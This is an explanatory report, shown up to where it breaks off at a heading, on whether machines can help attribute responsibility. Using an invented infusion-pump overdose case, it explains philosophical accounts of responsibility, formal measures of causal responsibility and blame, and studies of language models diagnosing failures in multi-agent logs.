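# Can automated systems take part in moral evaluation and in attributing responsibility?

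## What does it mean to attribute responsibility, and who does it?

To attribute responsibility is to judge that someone is answerable for an act or an outcome. Courts, accident investigators, employers, professional bodies and ordinary people all do this by comparing what happened with a moral, legal or professional standard. Computers now do some of this work. Software traces faults through a machine's logs, and a language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text) will write a verdict with reasons on request. How much of the work machines can do, and how much should stay with people, is a question for both ethics and jurisprudence, the theory of what law is and how judges justify their decisions.

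This section uses one invented case throughout. A hospital pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein gives an overdose. The manufacturer had shipped the pump with the wrong default dose. The pump accepts a correction only if the nurse at the bedside responds to an alarm and a second nurse then confirms the new dose; otherwise it delivers the default. The bedside nurse overrode the alarm, and no second nurse was there because the hospital had cut staff.

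Some people will say the nurse is responsible for the overdose, and others will say the maker or the hospital is. They could all be right, since they may be judging different acts by different standards.

### Six places in one relation

In *Responsibility and Technology* (2002), the Karlsruhe philosophers Hans Lenk and Matthias Maring treat responsibility as a relation with six places: someone is responsible for something, to someone, before a judging authority, under a standard, in some sphere of life. The Polish logician I. M. Bochenski had already analysed responsibility as a relation in 1947, but with only two or three places (a person, an action, and perhaps another person to whom the first answers). The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* illustrates the six-place version with a driver at a traffic light. The driver answers to pedestrians and other motorists for stopping, the police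 or the courts judge, traffic law is the standard, and driving a car is the sphere.

The pump case needs at least three such relations.

| Place | Nurse | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | the nurse at the bedside | the company that built the pump | the hospital as an organisation |
| For what? | overriding the alarm | shipping a wrong default dose | leaving the ward without a second nurse |
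| To whom? | the patient | the patient, and the hospitals that bought the pump | the patient, and its own nurses |
| Before whom? | the nursing regulator, or a court | a court, or the regulator of medical devices | a court, or a public inquiry |
| Under what standard? | the professional code on giving drugs | product safety law | the duty to staff a ward safely |
| In what sphere? | bedside care | making medical devices | running a hospital |

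A regulator that finds against the nurse and a court that finds against the maker do not contradict each other, because they have filled the six places differently. Two people have a real dispute if they fill all six in the same way and still disagree.

The number of places in the responsibility relation is not settled. In *Responsibility and Robot Ethics*, Janina Loh (2019) uses five and reports versions with three to seven. She does not count the sphere of responsibility separately, since the norms define it. For machines, the exact number matters less than the fact that the authority who judges and the standard it applies each have their own place, separate from the person who has to answer.

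### The machine as bearer and as evaluator

Saying that the pump itself is to blame makes the machine the bearer of responsibility, the one whom others hold responsible. Lenk and Maring think this absurd for computers, which they say are not moral beings. Lenk (1998), in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, adds a practical objection. The computer scientist Klaus Haefner had proposed locating responsibility within the information system because no single person can survey all its decisions. Lenk replies that people could then too easily shirk their own part by claiming that "the system did it". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, also reject the machine as bearer. They argue that an AI system is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, and that no legal system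 treats it as a legal person.

Suppose instead that the hospital gives a program the pump's log, the nurse's statement and the staffing rota, and the program reports that the nurse fell short of her professional code. The program now occupies the fourth place, that of evaluator, or at least does some of the evaluator's work, and nobody is blaming it for anything. This second use is the main subject here, and it is easy to separate from the question of whether a program can itself be responsible. A 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists whether computers can themselves be responsible as one topic and when people may responsibly give up decision-making power to them as another.

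Being unfit to be a bearer of responsibility does not by itself make a machine unfit to be an evaluator. A thermometer can show that a patient has a fever without being answerable for anything, though judging a nurse may be quite unlike reading a temperature. Loh holds that as long as we tie the ability to respond to personhood, inanimate things cannot be the authority, whereas the addressee (the "to whom") need not meet that bar. For example, a nurse still owes an answer to an unconscious patient. But the ability to respond is primarily something a bearer needs. Requiring it of the authority, who hears the response, takes a further argument, perhaps that a judge must also be able to answer for the judgement.

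Besides being accurate, an evaluator may need what philosophers call standing, the entitlement to blame or judge a particular person for a particular act (see the section on standing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*). The manager who cut the staff could be right that the nurse broke the code and still be in a poor position to reproach her for it.

### Cause, blame and liability

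"Responsible" can also mean several different things when applied to the same actor. The least demanding sense is causal responsibility, which means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. Porter and colleagues require only that an actor be *a* cause, and they suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome.

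The pump case shows why such a test is useful. If the nurse had heeded the alarm, the correction would still have failed because there was no second nurse, and if a second nurse had been there, it would still have failed because of the override. Neither lapse made the difference on its own. Yet the wrong default is sufficient for the overdose when combined with either the override or the missing nurse. Each lapse is a necessary element of one of these sufficient sets, and the default is a necessary element of both. The nurse, the maker and the hospital are therefore all causes under this test, and the pump is too, in this thin sense.

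Identifying the cause of a harm does not establish that anyone did wrong. Porter and colleagues mention that NHS England advises its patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it so strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated, provided investigators remember that causing harm is necessary but not sufficient for either moral responsibility or liability.

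To be blameworthy, or deserve blame, an agent must usually also meet two conditions. On the common view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), she must have had enough control over the act (the control condition) and been suitably aware of what she was doing (the knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition). The entry distinguishes four things she might need to be aware of: the act itself, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it.

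Nobody forced the nurse to override the alarm, so she controlled that, but whether she controlled the overdose is less clear. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident that she could not have avoided by acting differently, and with no colleague on the ward the nurse could not have corrected the dose. She might then deserve blame for the override but not for the harm. But the hospital can also argue that a second nurse would not have prevented the overdose, since she would have had nothing to confirm. If both arguments succeed, two parties who each neglected a safeguard escape blame for the harm it was there to prevent, and most people will feel that something has gone wrong in the reasoning.

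The knowledge condition is no easier to apply. In a real case from the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The same encyclopedia entry describes an operator who tended to ignore the machine's many cryptic error messages because she was used to them and most had nothing to do with patient safety. As a result, she failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient. Similarly, if the nurse in the pump case had silenced forty harmless alarms that night, she may not have known that this one mattered.

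Perhaps the nurse didn't understand the alarm because she never read the hospital's sheet explaining it. Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that the nurse is to blame for her ignorance only if she knew she was doing wrong when she left the sheet unread. If she didn't know, we have to look for a still earlier fault. Since people rarely do wrong in full awareness, this argument clears nearly everyone. Opponents reply that a belief can count even when the person isn't thinking of it at the time. For example, a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food still seems blameworthy. This reply looks more plausible, though it leaves open how much a tired nurse at the end of a shift should have remembered.

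Philosophers have a similar dispute about foresight. Some think responsibility requires foreseeing the specific kind of harm, while others think it requires foreseeing only that someone might be harmed. The managers who cut staff surely knew that some errors would now slip through, but they did not foresee this overdose. A human or machine evaluating them has to take a side, if only tacitly.

Answerability means being open to a demand for reasons and able to give them as one's own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes it from blameworthiness by what may follow the demand, since a person can reply before being blamed. The nurse might offer a justification, for instance that the patient was in acute danger and any delay would have been worse. If the justification holds, she did nothing faulty. Or she might concede the fault but offer the forty false alarms as an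 excuse and ask others not to blame her. She is open to blame only if both replies fail.

A person or organisation is legally liable when the law binds it to pay, repair or suffer punishment. For negligence in the common law, Porter and colleagues list four elements: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of that duty. Some forms of liability, such as those for defective products and those placed on employers, do not require moral fault. The party held liable also need not be the one most at fault. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues see a wider tendency to blame the nearest human operator, which in the pump case is the nurse, even though the nearest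 operator is often not the most culpable.

### Levels of responsibility, and what nobody can hand over

Lenk and Maring sort responsibilities into levels. The most general is action responsibility, responsibility for the results of what one does or omits. They regard it as a schema which stays empty until somebody fills it with more definite norms. Role responsibility fills it with the duties of a job or task. Universal moral responsibility fills it with what anyone in the same situation would owe to those whose well-being is at stake. (In the 2002 text legal responsibility stands beside these two on the second level, while the encyclopedia article speaks of three basic levels and counts legal duties among the roles. The difference does no harm here.)

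All the levels can apply to a single act. The nurse is responsible for the override as her own action, as a breach of her role, and as a risk she imposed on a helpless person. When the levels conflict, Lenk and Maring propose that universal moral responsibility should generally take priority over role responsibility, and safety over economic considerations. So even if a manager correctly says that keeping to the budget was his job, he has not answered the objection.

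Their most consequential claim is that moral responsibility cannot be delegated. People can delegate tasks and the competence to carry them out, but they do not necessarily stop being responsible when they do. Nor, on their view, does moral responsibility shrink when many people share it. They illustrate the temptation to leave it to others with a story about wine-growers who agree to contribute two litres each to a barrel for their clergyman. Each pours in water, trusting the others to bring wine, and the first glass drawn at the celebration is pure water.

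Shares of responsibility may still differ, because responsibility grows with power, influence and knowledge. The hospital's director could bear more than the nurse. But Lenk and Maring think comparisons ("more than", "less than") suit moral responsibility better than percentages. Lenk admitted in 1998 that much work remained to reconcile unequal shares with the claim that sharing responsibility never dilutes it.

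The claim proves less about machines than it may seem to. Lenk, in *What is Responsibility?* (2006), says that morality excludes the shuffling-off of responsibility "even by definition", but a definition does not settle which tasks a hospital may automate. In 2002 he and Maring extended the thesis to computers, writing that people cannot morally give up their power of decision to them, but they added that this thesis still needed elaboration. If they are right, a hospital board that lets a program judge the nurse has delegated a task and remains morally responsible for how that task goes. That leaves open whether it was wrong to delegate the task. It also does not resolve the worry about a responsibility gap, in which nobody controls or understands the machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for it.

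### Four tiers of evaluation

"Judging the nurse" involves several tasks, and a machine might be fit for some but not others. This report divides them into four tiers, from lowest to highest. The division is a way to organize the tasks and does not come from Lenk and Maring or any established theory.

1. **Establishing causes.** Someone finds out what led to the overdose: the default, the override, the empty place on the rota.
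2. **Applying a standard.** Someone compares what the nurse, the maker and the hospital did with what a given norm required of them.
3. **Giving a binding verdict.** Someone with the authority to do so decides the matter, and the decision takes effect. The nurse loses her licence, say, or the maker has to pay.
4. **Setting the standards.** Someone decides what the norms should be, for instance how many nurses a ward must have at night, or whether a pump may have a default dose at all.

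In terms of the six places, the first three tiers are work for the judging authority, although a court will often leave much of it to investigators and expert witnesses. Only the binding verdict strictly requires authority. An engineer can establish causes, and a newspaper columnist can hold the nurse to her professional code, without anyone having to obey them. Setting the standards fills the place that the other tiers take as already filled, and legislatures and professional bodies do most of this work. Standards have to exist before anyone can apply them, so the "highest" tier is not the last in time.

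The tiers are tasks that an evaluator carries out, whereas Lenk and Maring's levels are kinds of responsibility that a bearer has. Every tier can come up at every level. For the nurse's role responsibility, for example, an investigator reconstructs the override, an assessor compares it with the professional code, a disciplinary panel rules, and a nursing council writes the code. For her universal moral responsibility, there may be nobody who can bind her. Lenk remarks that morality, unlike law, has no power to enforce sanctions, so the third tier there is limited to something like public condemnation or her own conscience.

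The tiers are not completely separate, because a finding of fact can depend on a norm. We count the absence of a second nurse among the causes of the overdose, but not the absence of an off-duty surgeon who might also have noticed the dose, at least partly because the ward was supposed to have a second nurse.

For establishing causes, the question is whether a program can identify the right contributors from a log and a rota, and whether it makes sense for it to specify how much each contributed. For applying a standard, the question is whether a program that reaches the same conclusion about the nurse as a careful assessor has judged her or only predicted what an assessor would say, and whether that matters if the conclusion is correct. A binding verdict raises the question of what the nurse may demand from whoever ends her career, and whether a human signature under a machine's finding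 is enough to meet that demand. Setting the standards raises the question of who has the right to decide what hospitals owe their patients. Making the machine more accurate might do nothing to answer that question.

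## Can a machine work out who caused an outcome, and by how much?

A computer can calculate who caused the overdose and assign a number to each contribution once someone has specified how the pump, the nurses and the hospital affect one another. Most formal work on this uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and an equation for each variable the model is meant to explain. Each equation determines its variable's value from the values of the others.

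The pump case needs four variables, each with the value 0 or 1. D is 1 if the default dose is wrong, O is 1 if the bedside nurse overrides the alarm, S is 1 if the second nurse is missing, and H is 1 if the patient gets an overdose. The equation for H is

H = D × max(O, S)

The overdose (H) happens if the default is wrong (D) and at least one of the two safeguards fails (O or S). Background conditions that the model leaves unexplained (a factory mistake, a busy shift, a budget) determine D, O and S. On the night in question, all three are 1, so H is 1.

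The equation also covers situations that never happened and so are not in that night's log. To find out what would have happened if the nurse had heeded the alarm, we set O to 0 by hand, leave D and S as they were, and recompute H. The result is 1 × max(0, 1) = 1, so the patient still gets the overdose.

### What counts as a cause

The obvious test is that A caused B only if B would not have happened without A. As we saw, neither the override nor the missing nurse counts as a cause under this test. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses a simpler example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Under this test, her throw was not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it.

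The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that keeps the comparison with what would have happened, but allows one to make it under changed circumstances. On their definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both really occurred.
2. One can pick out some of the other variables, call them W, and hold them at chosen values so that (a) changing X now makes the outcome disappear, and (b) with X back at x the outcome occurs, even if one resets any of the variables outside W to the values they actually had.
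3. X contains nothing superfluous. (Suzy's throwing and sneezing is not a cause, because the throw suffices.)

To test the override, we let W be the default and the second nurse. We keep the default wrong and suppose that the second nurse was there (S = 0). The overdose then happens if the bedside nurse overrides the alarm and doesn't if she heeds it, so the override is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second nurse's absence. The wrong default counts as a cause without changing any other fact. The legal test in the previous section gave the same three causes.

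Condition 2(b) can distinguish Suzy from Billy, depending on the model's variables. If the model records only who throws and whether the bottle shatters, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and both are causes. Now add two variables for whose rock hits the bottle, with the rule that Billy's hits only if Suzy's hasn't. Billy's throw matters only if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw. But 2(b) lets us reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, "no", and then the bottle stays whole even though Billy threw, so Billy is no longer a cause. The event and the definition are the same in both models, so the different results come from the choice of variables.

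### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility to the account so far, in which something either is a cause or isn't. Let k be the smallest number of other changes one has to suppose before the outcome depends on a factor. That factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it is not a cause.

They explain this with elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. The five who voted against the winner have degree 0.

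In the pump case, the wrong default has degree 1, because correcting it alone prevents the overdose. The override and the missing nurse each have degree 1/2, because each becomes decisive only after one other change.

These degrees add up to 2 in the pump case and to 6 in the close election, so they are not shares of a whole. A degree of 1 means that the factor was critical, and other factors can be critical too. Chockler and Halpern apply the measure to checking computer systems, where a component has degree 1 if nothing else makes up for its failure.

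Some evidence also suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to the members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their judgements better than either the simple test of what would have happened otherwise or a rule based on how far off each player's count was. These results support the measure as a description of how people judge, but they don't show that those judgements are correct.

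### The Shapley value

Another measure comes from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group produces among its members. Imagine the three factors arriving one after another in some order, and credit the overdose to whichever factor completes it. Then average over all possible orders. (The orders are imaginary and have nothing to do with what happened first in the hospital.)

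The three factors can be added in six orders. The wrong default completes the conditions for the overdose in the four orders where at least one failed safeguard comes before it. The override completes them only in the order default, override, missing nurse, and the missing nurse only in the order default, missing nurse, override. So the default gets 4/6 = 2/3 of the responsibility, and the two failed safeguards get 1/6 each.

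Both measures rank the default first, but it scores twice as much as each failed safeguard under Chockler and Halpern's measure and four times as much under Shapley's. If a pharmacist also had to check the dose and failed to, Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility would be 1 for the default and 1/3 for each safeguard, while the Shapley values would be 3/4 and 1/12. In general, with n failed safeguards, the default scores n times as much as each safeguard under Chockler and Halpern's measure and n² times as much under Shapley's.

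The results differ because the methods measure different things. The degree of responsibility depends on how close a factor came to being decisive on that night, and one factor's degree doesn't limit another's. The Shapley value divides a fixed total of 1 among the factors, so a larger share for one leaves less for the others.

Whether to use the Shapley value or the degree of responsibility depends on what the number is for. If the maker, the hospital and the nurse's insurer must split one compensation payment, they need shares that add up to the whole, which the Shapley value provides. A court may well prefer to divide the payment by fault, which the Shapley value ignores. A safety engineer who wants to know which single repair would have prevented the overdose doesn't need the numbers to add up, and should prefer the degree of responsibility.

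It is not obvious that either measure is right for moral blame. If the second nurse had been on the ward to confirm the dose, the override would have had a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. Because the hospital also failed, these drop to 1/2 and 1/6. Lenk and Maring deny that moral responsibility shrinks when others share it. If they are right, neither number measures moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern would probably accept that conclusion, since they deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives. They say that President Truman was without question partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done.

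### Belief, alternatives and cost

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. To bring in the agent's ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. For every situation s that the agent thought possible, take the degree of responsibility dr(s) that the act would have there, multiply it by the probability Pr(s) that the agent gave to that situation, and add up the results:

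blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s)

One example is a firing squad of ten marksmen in which only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Let p be the probability the nurse gave to the dose being wrong, and q the probability she gave to the second nurse being missing. If the two are independent, her degree of blame for overriding the alarm is p × (1 − q/2). Suppose forty false alarms had led her to put p at 0.02, and she knew she was alone, so q is 1. Her degree of blame is then 0.01. If she had wrongly believed a colleague was on the ward, so q was 0, it would have been 0.02. Knowing about the staff cuts therefore halves her blame, because she knew her own response mattered less, though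 this result is a little odd.

The result depends much more on whose beliefs go into the formula. If the hospital's information sheet explained that this alarm is right nine times out of ten, and she should have read it, then p should have been 0.9 and her degree of blame is 0.45. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect that the doctor had not heard of. His degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed and high relative to what he would have learned from the medical literature, and they leave it to lawyers to argue about which applies. They add that legal theorists have also considered the agent's beliefs after the event.

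Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a different measure in 2018, which brings in the alternatives. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, put it in roughly this form. Compare the act a with an alternative a′, and see how much less likely the bad outcome would have been under the alternative:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, P(outcome given a) − P(outcome given a′))

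Blameworthiness is then δ multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller the more sacrifice the alternative would have required. An agent who could have avoided a large risk with little sacrifice is very blameworthy, but much less so if avoiding it would have required a ruinous one.

Applied to the known facts of the pump case, before any discount for cost, this measure disagrees sharply with the other two.

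| | Wrong default | Override | Missing second nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Fall in the outcome's probability if this alone had been different | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros repeat the puzzle from the previous section, in which the nurse and the hospital each escape blame because of the other's neglect. In 2019, Meir Friedenberg and Halpern suggested assessing a group's blameworthiness first and then dividing it among the members with the Shapley value. If the nurse and the hospital count as one group, they could have prevented the overdose together, and each gets half of the pair's blame. But somebody has to decide that a nurse and her employer belong in one group, and the nurse may dispute that decision.

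The zero for the hospital also depends on treating the override as a fact. The managers who cut the staff did not know about this one alarm and could only consider the risk over many nights. Suppose that one treatment in a hundred starts with a wrong default, and that nurses override one such alarm in five. Without a second nurse, all of these wrong defaults lead to an overdose, a probability of 0.01. With a second nurse, only the overridden ones do, a probability of 0.002. The staff cut therefore raised the probability of an overdose by 0.008, or eighty overdoses in ten thousand treatments. The share of that increase for which the hospital is excused because nurses are expensive depends entirely on the discount factor, which the mathematics does not determine.

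### Blaming a person and a program together

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use this measure for decisions that a person and an AI system make together. They criticise earlier methods based on the Shapley value because these may assign more blame to whoever does more of the work. This is a reasonable concern on a busy ward, where a nurse who handles most of the alarms also has the most chances to get one wrong.

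One study considers an AI system that decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a human to decide. Its method compares each error with what would have happened if a human had decided every case. An error is avoidable if the human would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. The method holds the human responsible only for inevitable errors in flagged cases. It assigns responsibility for all other errors to the AI system and whoever designed the mechanism that flags uncertain cases.

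A test of this method on pneumonia diagnosis used 5,863 chest X-rays. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, fell from 0.896 for the "human" alone to 0.831 for the joint arrangement. The joint arrangement made 158 errors: 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The method holds the AI system and its designer responsible for the first two groups, a total of 156 errors, and the human for the remaining 2.

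No doctor took part, however. A stronger image classifier stood in for the human and a weaker one for the AI system. In the 83 inevitable, unflagged cases, flagging would not have prevented the error, because the stronger classifier would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues admit that holding the AI system responsible for these cases may seem counterintuitive, but argue that a trustworthy system should always consider asking for help. That may be a good standard, but then the standard, rather than a causal calculation, determines who is responsible for more than half of the errors.

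Their other case study, on essay grading, is weaker. GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders, and the combined grades agreed with the official ones at 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement. They subtract this from 1 and report a blameworthiness of 0.522. By their own definition, they should have compared the combined grades with those of humans alone, who would not have agreed perfectly with the official grades either.

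### Where the value judgements enter

Choosing the variables is the first value judgement. The previous section mentioned an off-duty surgeon who might have noticed the wrong dose. Let A be 1 if she is away, and suppose she would certainly have stepped in if present. The equation becomes H = D × max(O, S) × A. Her presence alone would have prevented the overdose, so her absence has degree of responsibility 1, twice that of the nurse who overrode the alarm. This is absurd, since she was asleep at home and had no duty to the ward.

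Adding her also changes the others' shares. The default's Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 5/12, and her absence receives 5/12. If a maker's compensation bill depended on Shapley values, the maker would have a strong incentive to find more people who could have intervened. But its degree of responsibility stays at 1 however many bystanders it finds.

One can leave the surgeon out of the model, or keep her in and say that her presence at night would have been abnormal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that accounts for normality and typicality, because these are known to affect which causes people pick out. Chockler and Halpern allow for something similar by ruling out unreasonable suppositions. In the detailed version of the rock-throwing model, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if one may suppose that Billy throws and misses, and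 1/2 if that supposition is ruled out because he never misses.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what is supposed to happen, and the difference matters in the pump case. If the nurses on this ward override most alarms, an override is statistically normal but still breaks the rules. A program that learned what is normal from the ward's logs could treat the override as part of the background and identify something else as the cause, so someone has to specify which meaning the program should use.

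How much an agent should give up to prevent an outcome, and what the agent ought to have believed, are value judgements too, as the discount factor and the unread information sheet showed. Once people have settled all this, a computer can calculate the rest, though the calculation can be hard for models with many variables. For models with only yes-or-no variables, deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast for every large model. A model with four variables is small enough that this doesn't matter.

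### Finding the cause in a log

In practice, an investigator has to work out from a log what depended on what, without being given the equations. The best evidence on whether programs can do this comes from failures of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. Their logs are fairly complete, and researchers can collect hundreds of failures without harming anyone.

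Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work as a team. They count a step as a decisive error if the team would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps changed accordingly. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts read the logs, spending 23 to 31 hours each, and named one responsible agent and one decisive step per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers and settled these by discussion.

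Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, and the model named the right one in 53.5% of cases. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but succeeded in only 14.2% of cases. In logs of at most ten steps, every method was worse than random guessing at finding the step when the model was not given the correct answer to the team's task. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell to almost zero.

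The methods did better in aggregate. Across all the failures of one system, each method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. That helps an engineer decide which part to improve, but it would not help a nurse whose own case they got wrong.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but some of the difficulty lay in the logs, which recorded what each agent produced but not what it was told. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that the failure cannot be reliably attributed from such a log in at least 21% of the 184 cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records. Given these records, a diagnosing program identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution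 in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still finds every method it compares markedly less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

Chen and colleagues also redefined the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes a mistake and the agent assigned to check for it misses it, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the team could still have recovered until then.

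In the pump case, a program can apply a rule correctly and still name any of three parties, depending on the rule and the records it sees. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the maker is responsible because it made the earliest decisive error. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the hospital is responsible because once the shift began without a second nurse, nobody could have corrected the dose. But if the program sees only the pump's log, which has the alarm and the override but not the rota, the last missed chance to recover appears to be the nurse's.

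### When the experts disagree

All these accuracy figures assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. Three experienced engineers independently marked every step they thought helped cause the failure in 289 logs, without guidance on what the system should have done. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The engineers often disagreed because they had different ideas of the right approach. For example, if the system started with code, an engineer who thinks it should have searched the web first would see a mistake, while one who accepts either approach would not.

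They therefore scored language models on how well their ranking of steps matched the engineers', giving more weight to steps that more engineers had marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on the longer logs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on the shorter ones, where a random ranking scored 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier poor results came from how others had set up the test, not from any inability of the models.

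This seems too strong, because a ranking score and a rate of correct answers are hard to compare, and experts do not always disagree this much. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure in each of 486 logs, setting aside mistakes that an agent later repaired. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.91 on shorter logs and 0.67 on long ones about programming. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but these annotators probably agreed more partly because they had all been told which kind of cause to look for.

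### Running it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to diagnosing failures by reading logs, because a reader, human or machine, can see that something preceded the failure but cannot tell whether it caused it. In their own work on attacks against AI agents, the harmful content had reached the agent through a service's response, rather than a local file, in 84.9% of the successful attacks. But 84.6% of the test tasks they had labelled used that route to begin with, and after adjustment they found no clear difference in how dangerous the two routes were.

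One way to find what caused a failure is to carry out the comparison that definitions of cause describe, by restoring the system to its state at some step, changing one thing, and letting it continue. Who&When Pro, a collection of failures, uses this idea. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although failures with one planted error may be simpler than natural ones.

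*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to test a diagnosis of why a model failed. A small language model works in the simulated back office of an online shop and fails, for instance by refunding the wrong amount. A second model reads the log, picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the first model continue. It does this five times. Because the first model might have succeeded on a second try anyway, the program also replays the original action five times and subtracts that success rate from the success rate with the new action.

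On 62 failures averaging 66 steps each, the best of 13 recent models (Grok 4.7) raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. No difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and no model repaired five of the failures. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, although an earlier analysis had found that always naming the last step gives the right answer 67 to 96 per cent of the time on existing tests. Some of the success that programs have had at finding causes may therefore come from a shortcut that replay exposes.

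Current models can often find a repair that works. This is narrower than finding the original cause, as Canale and Soulis point out, and it is also narrower than finding everyone who contributed. Their test changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. In the pump case, only correcting the default would prevent the overdose, so the override and the missing nurse would score 0, although each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. To find them, a program has to try changes in pairs, and a log of 66 steps has 2,145 pairs. The Causal Agent Replay method gives Shapley credit to steps that interact, but its developer has so far validated it only on synthetic models.

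Replay can also go wrong unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test system at 24 points and restored it several times from each. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the system's tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The final results had never differed, so checking only those would have missed the problem. Canale and Soulis guard against this by working in an environment without chance events and checking that every recorded observation recurs exactly before they change anything.

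Much less can be replayed in a hospital. An engineer can put the same pump on a bench, load the same software and try out different responses to the alarm. Nobody can restore the nurse or the patient to the state they were in at three in the morning. Somebody still has to write the equations for the human part of the case by hand, using witnesses, rotas and judgement about what people would have done. Even where replay is possible, it doesn't always isolate a cause. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing the failures of customer-service agents that, where feasible, varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately. When this fails to isolate the cause, the system keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". A program investigating the overdose would need at least that option.

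## Do language models assign blame as people do?

Suppose the investigators have found that the wrong default, the override and the missing second nurse all contributed to the overdose. Someone now has to compare what each party did with what a standard required. Language models will do this on request. Three studies from 2026 compare their verdicts with people's, and a fourth compares each model's verdicts with its own verdicts on a reworded case. (Whether such output counts as judgement in the full sense is a question for the next section. Here, to judge is only to give a verdict.)

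### How much blame, and for whom

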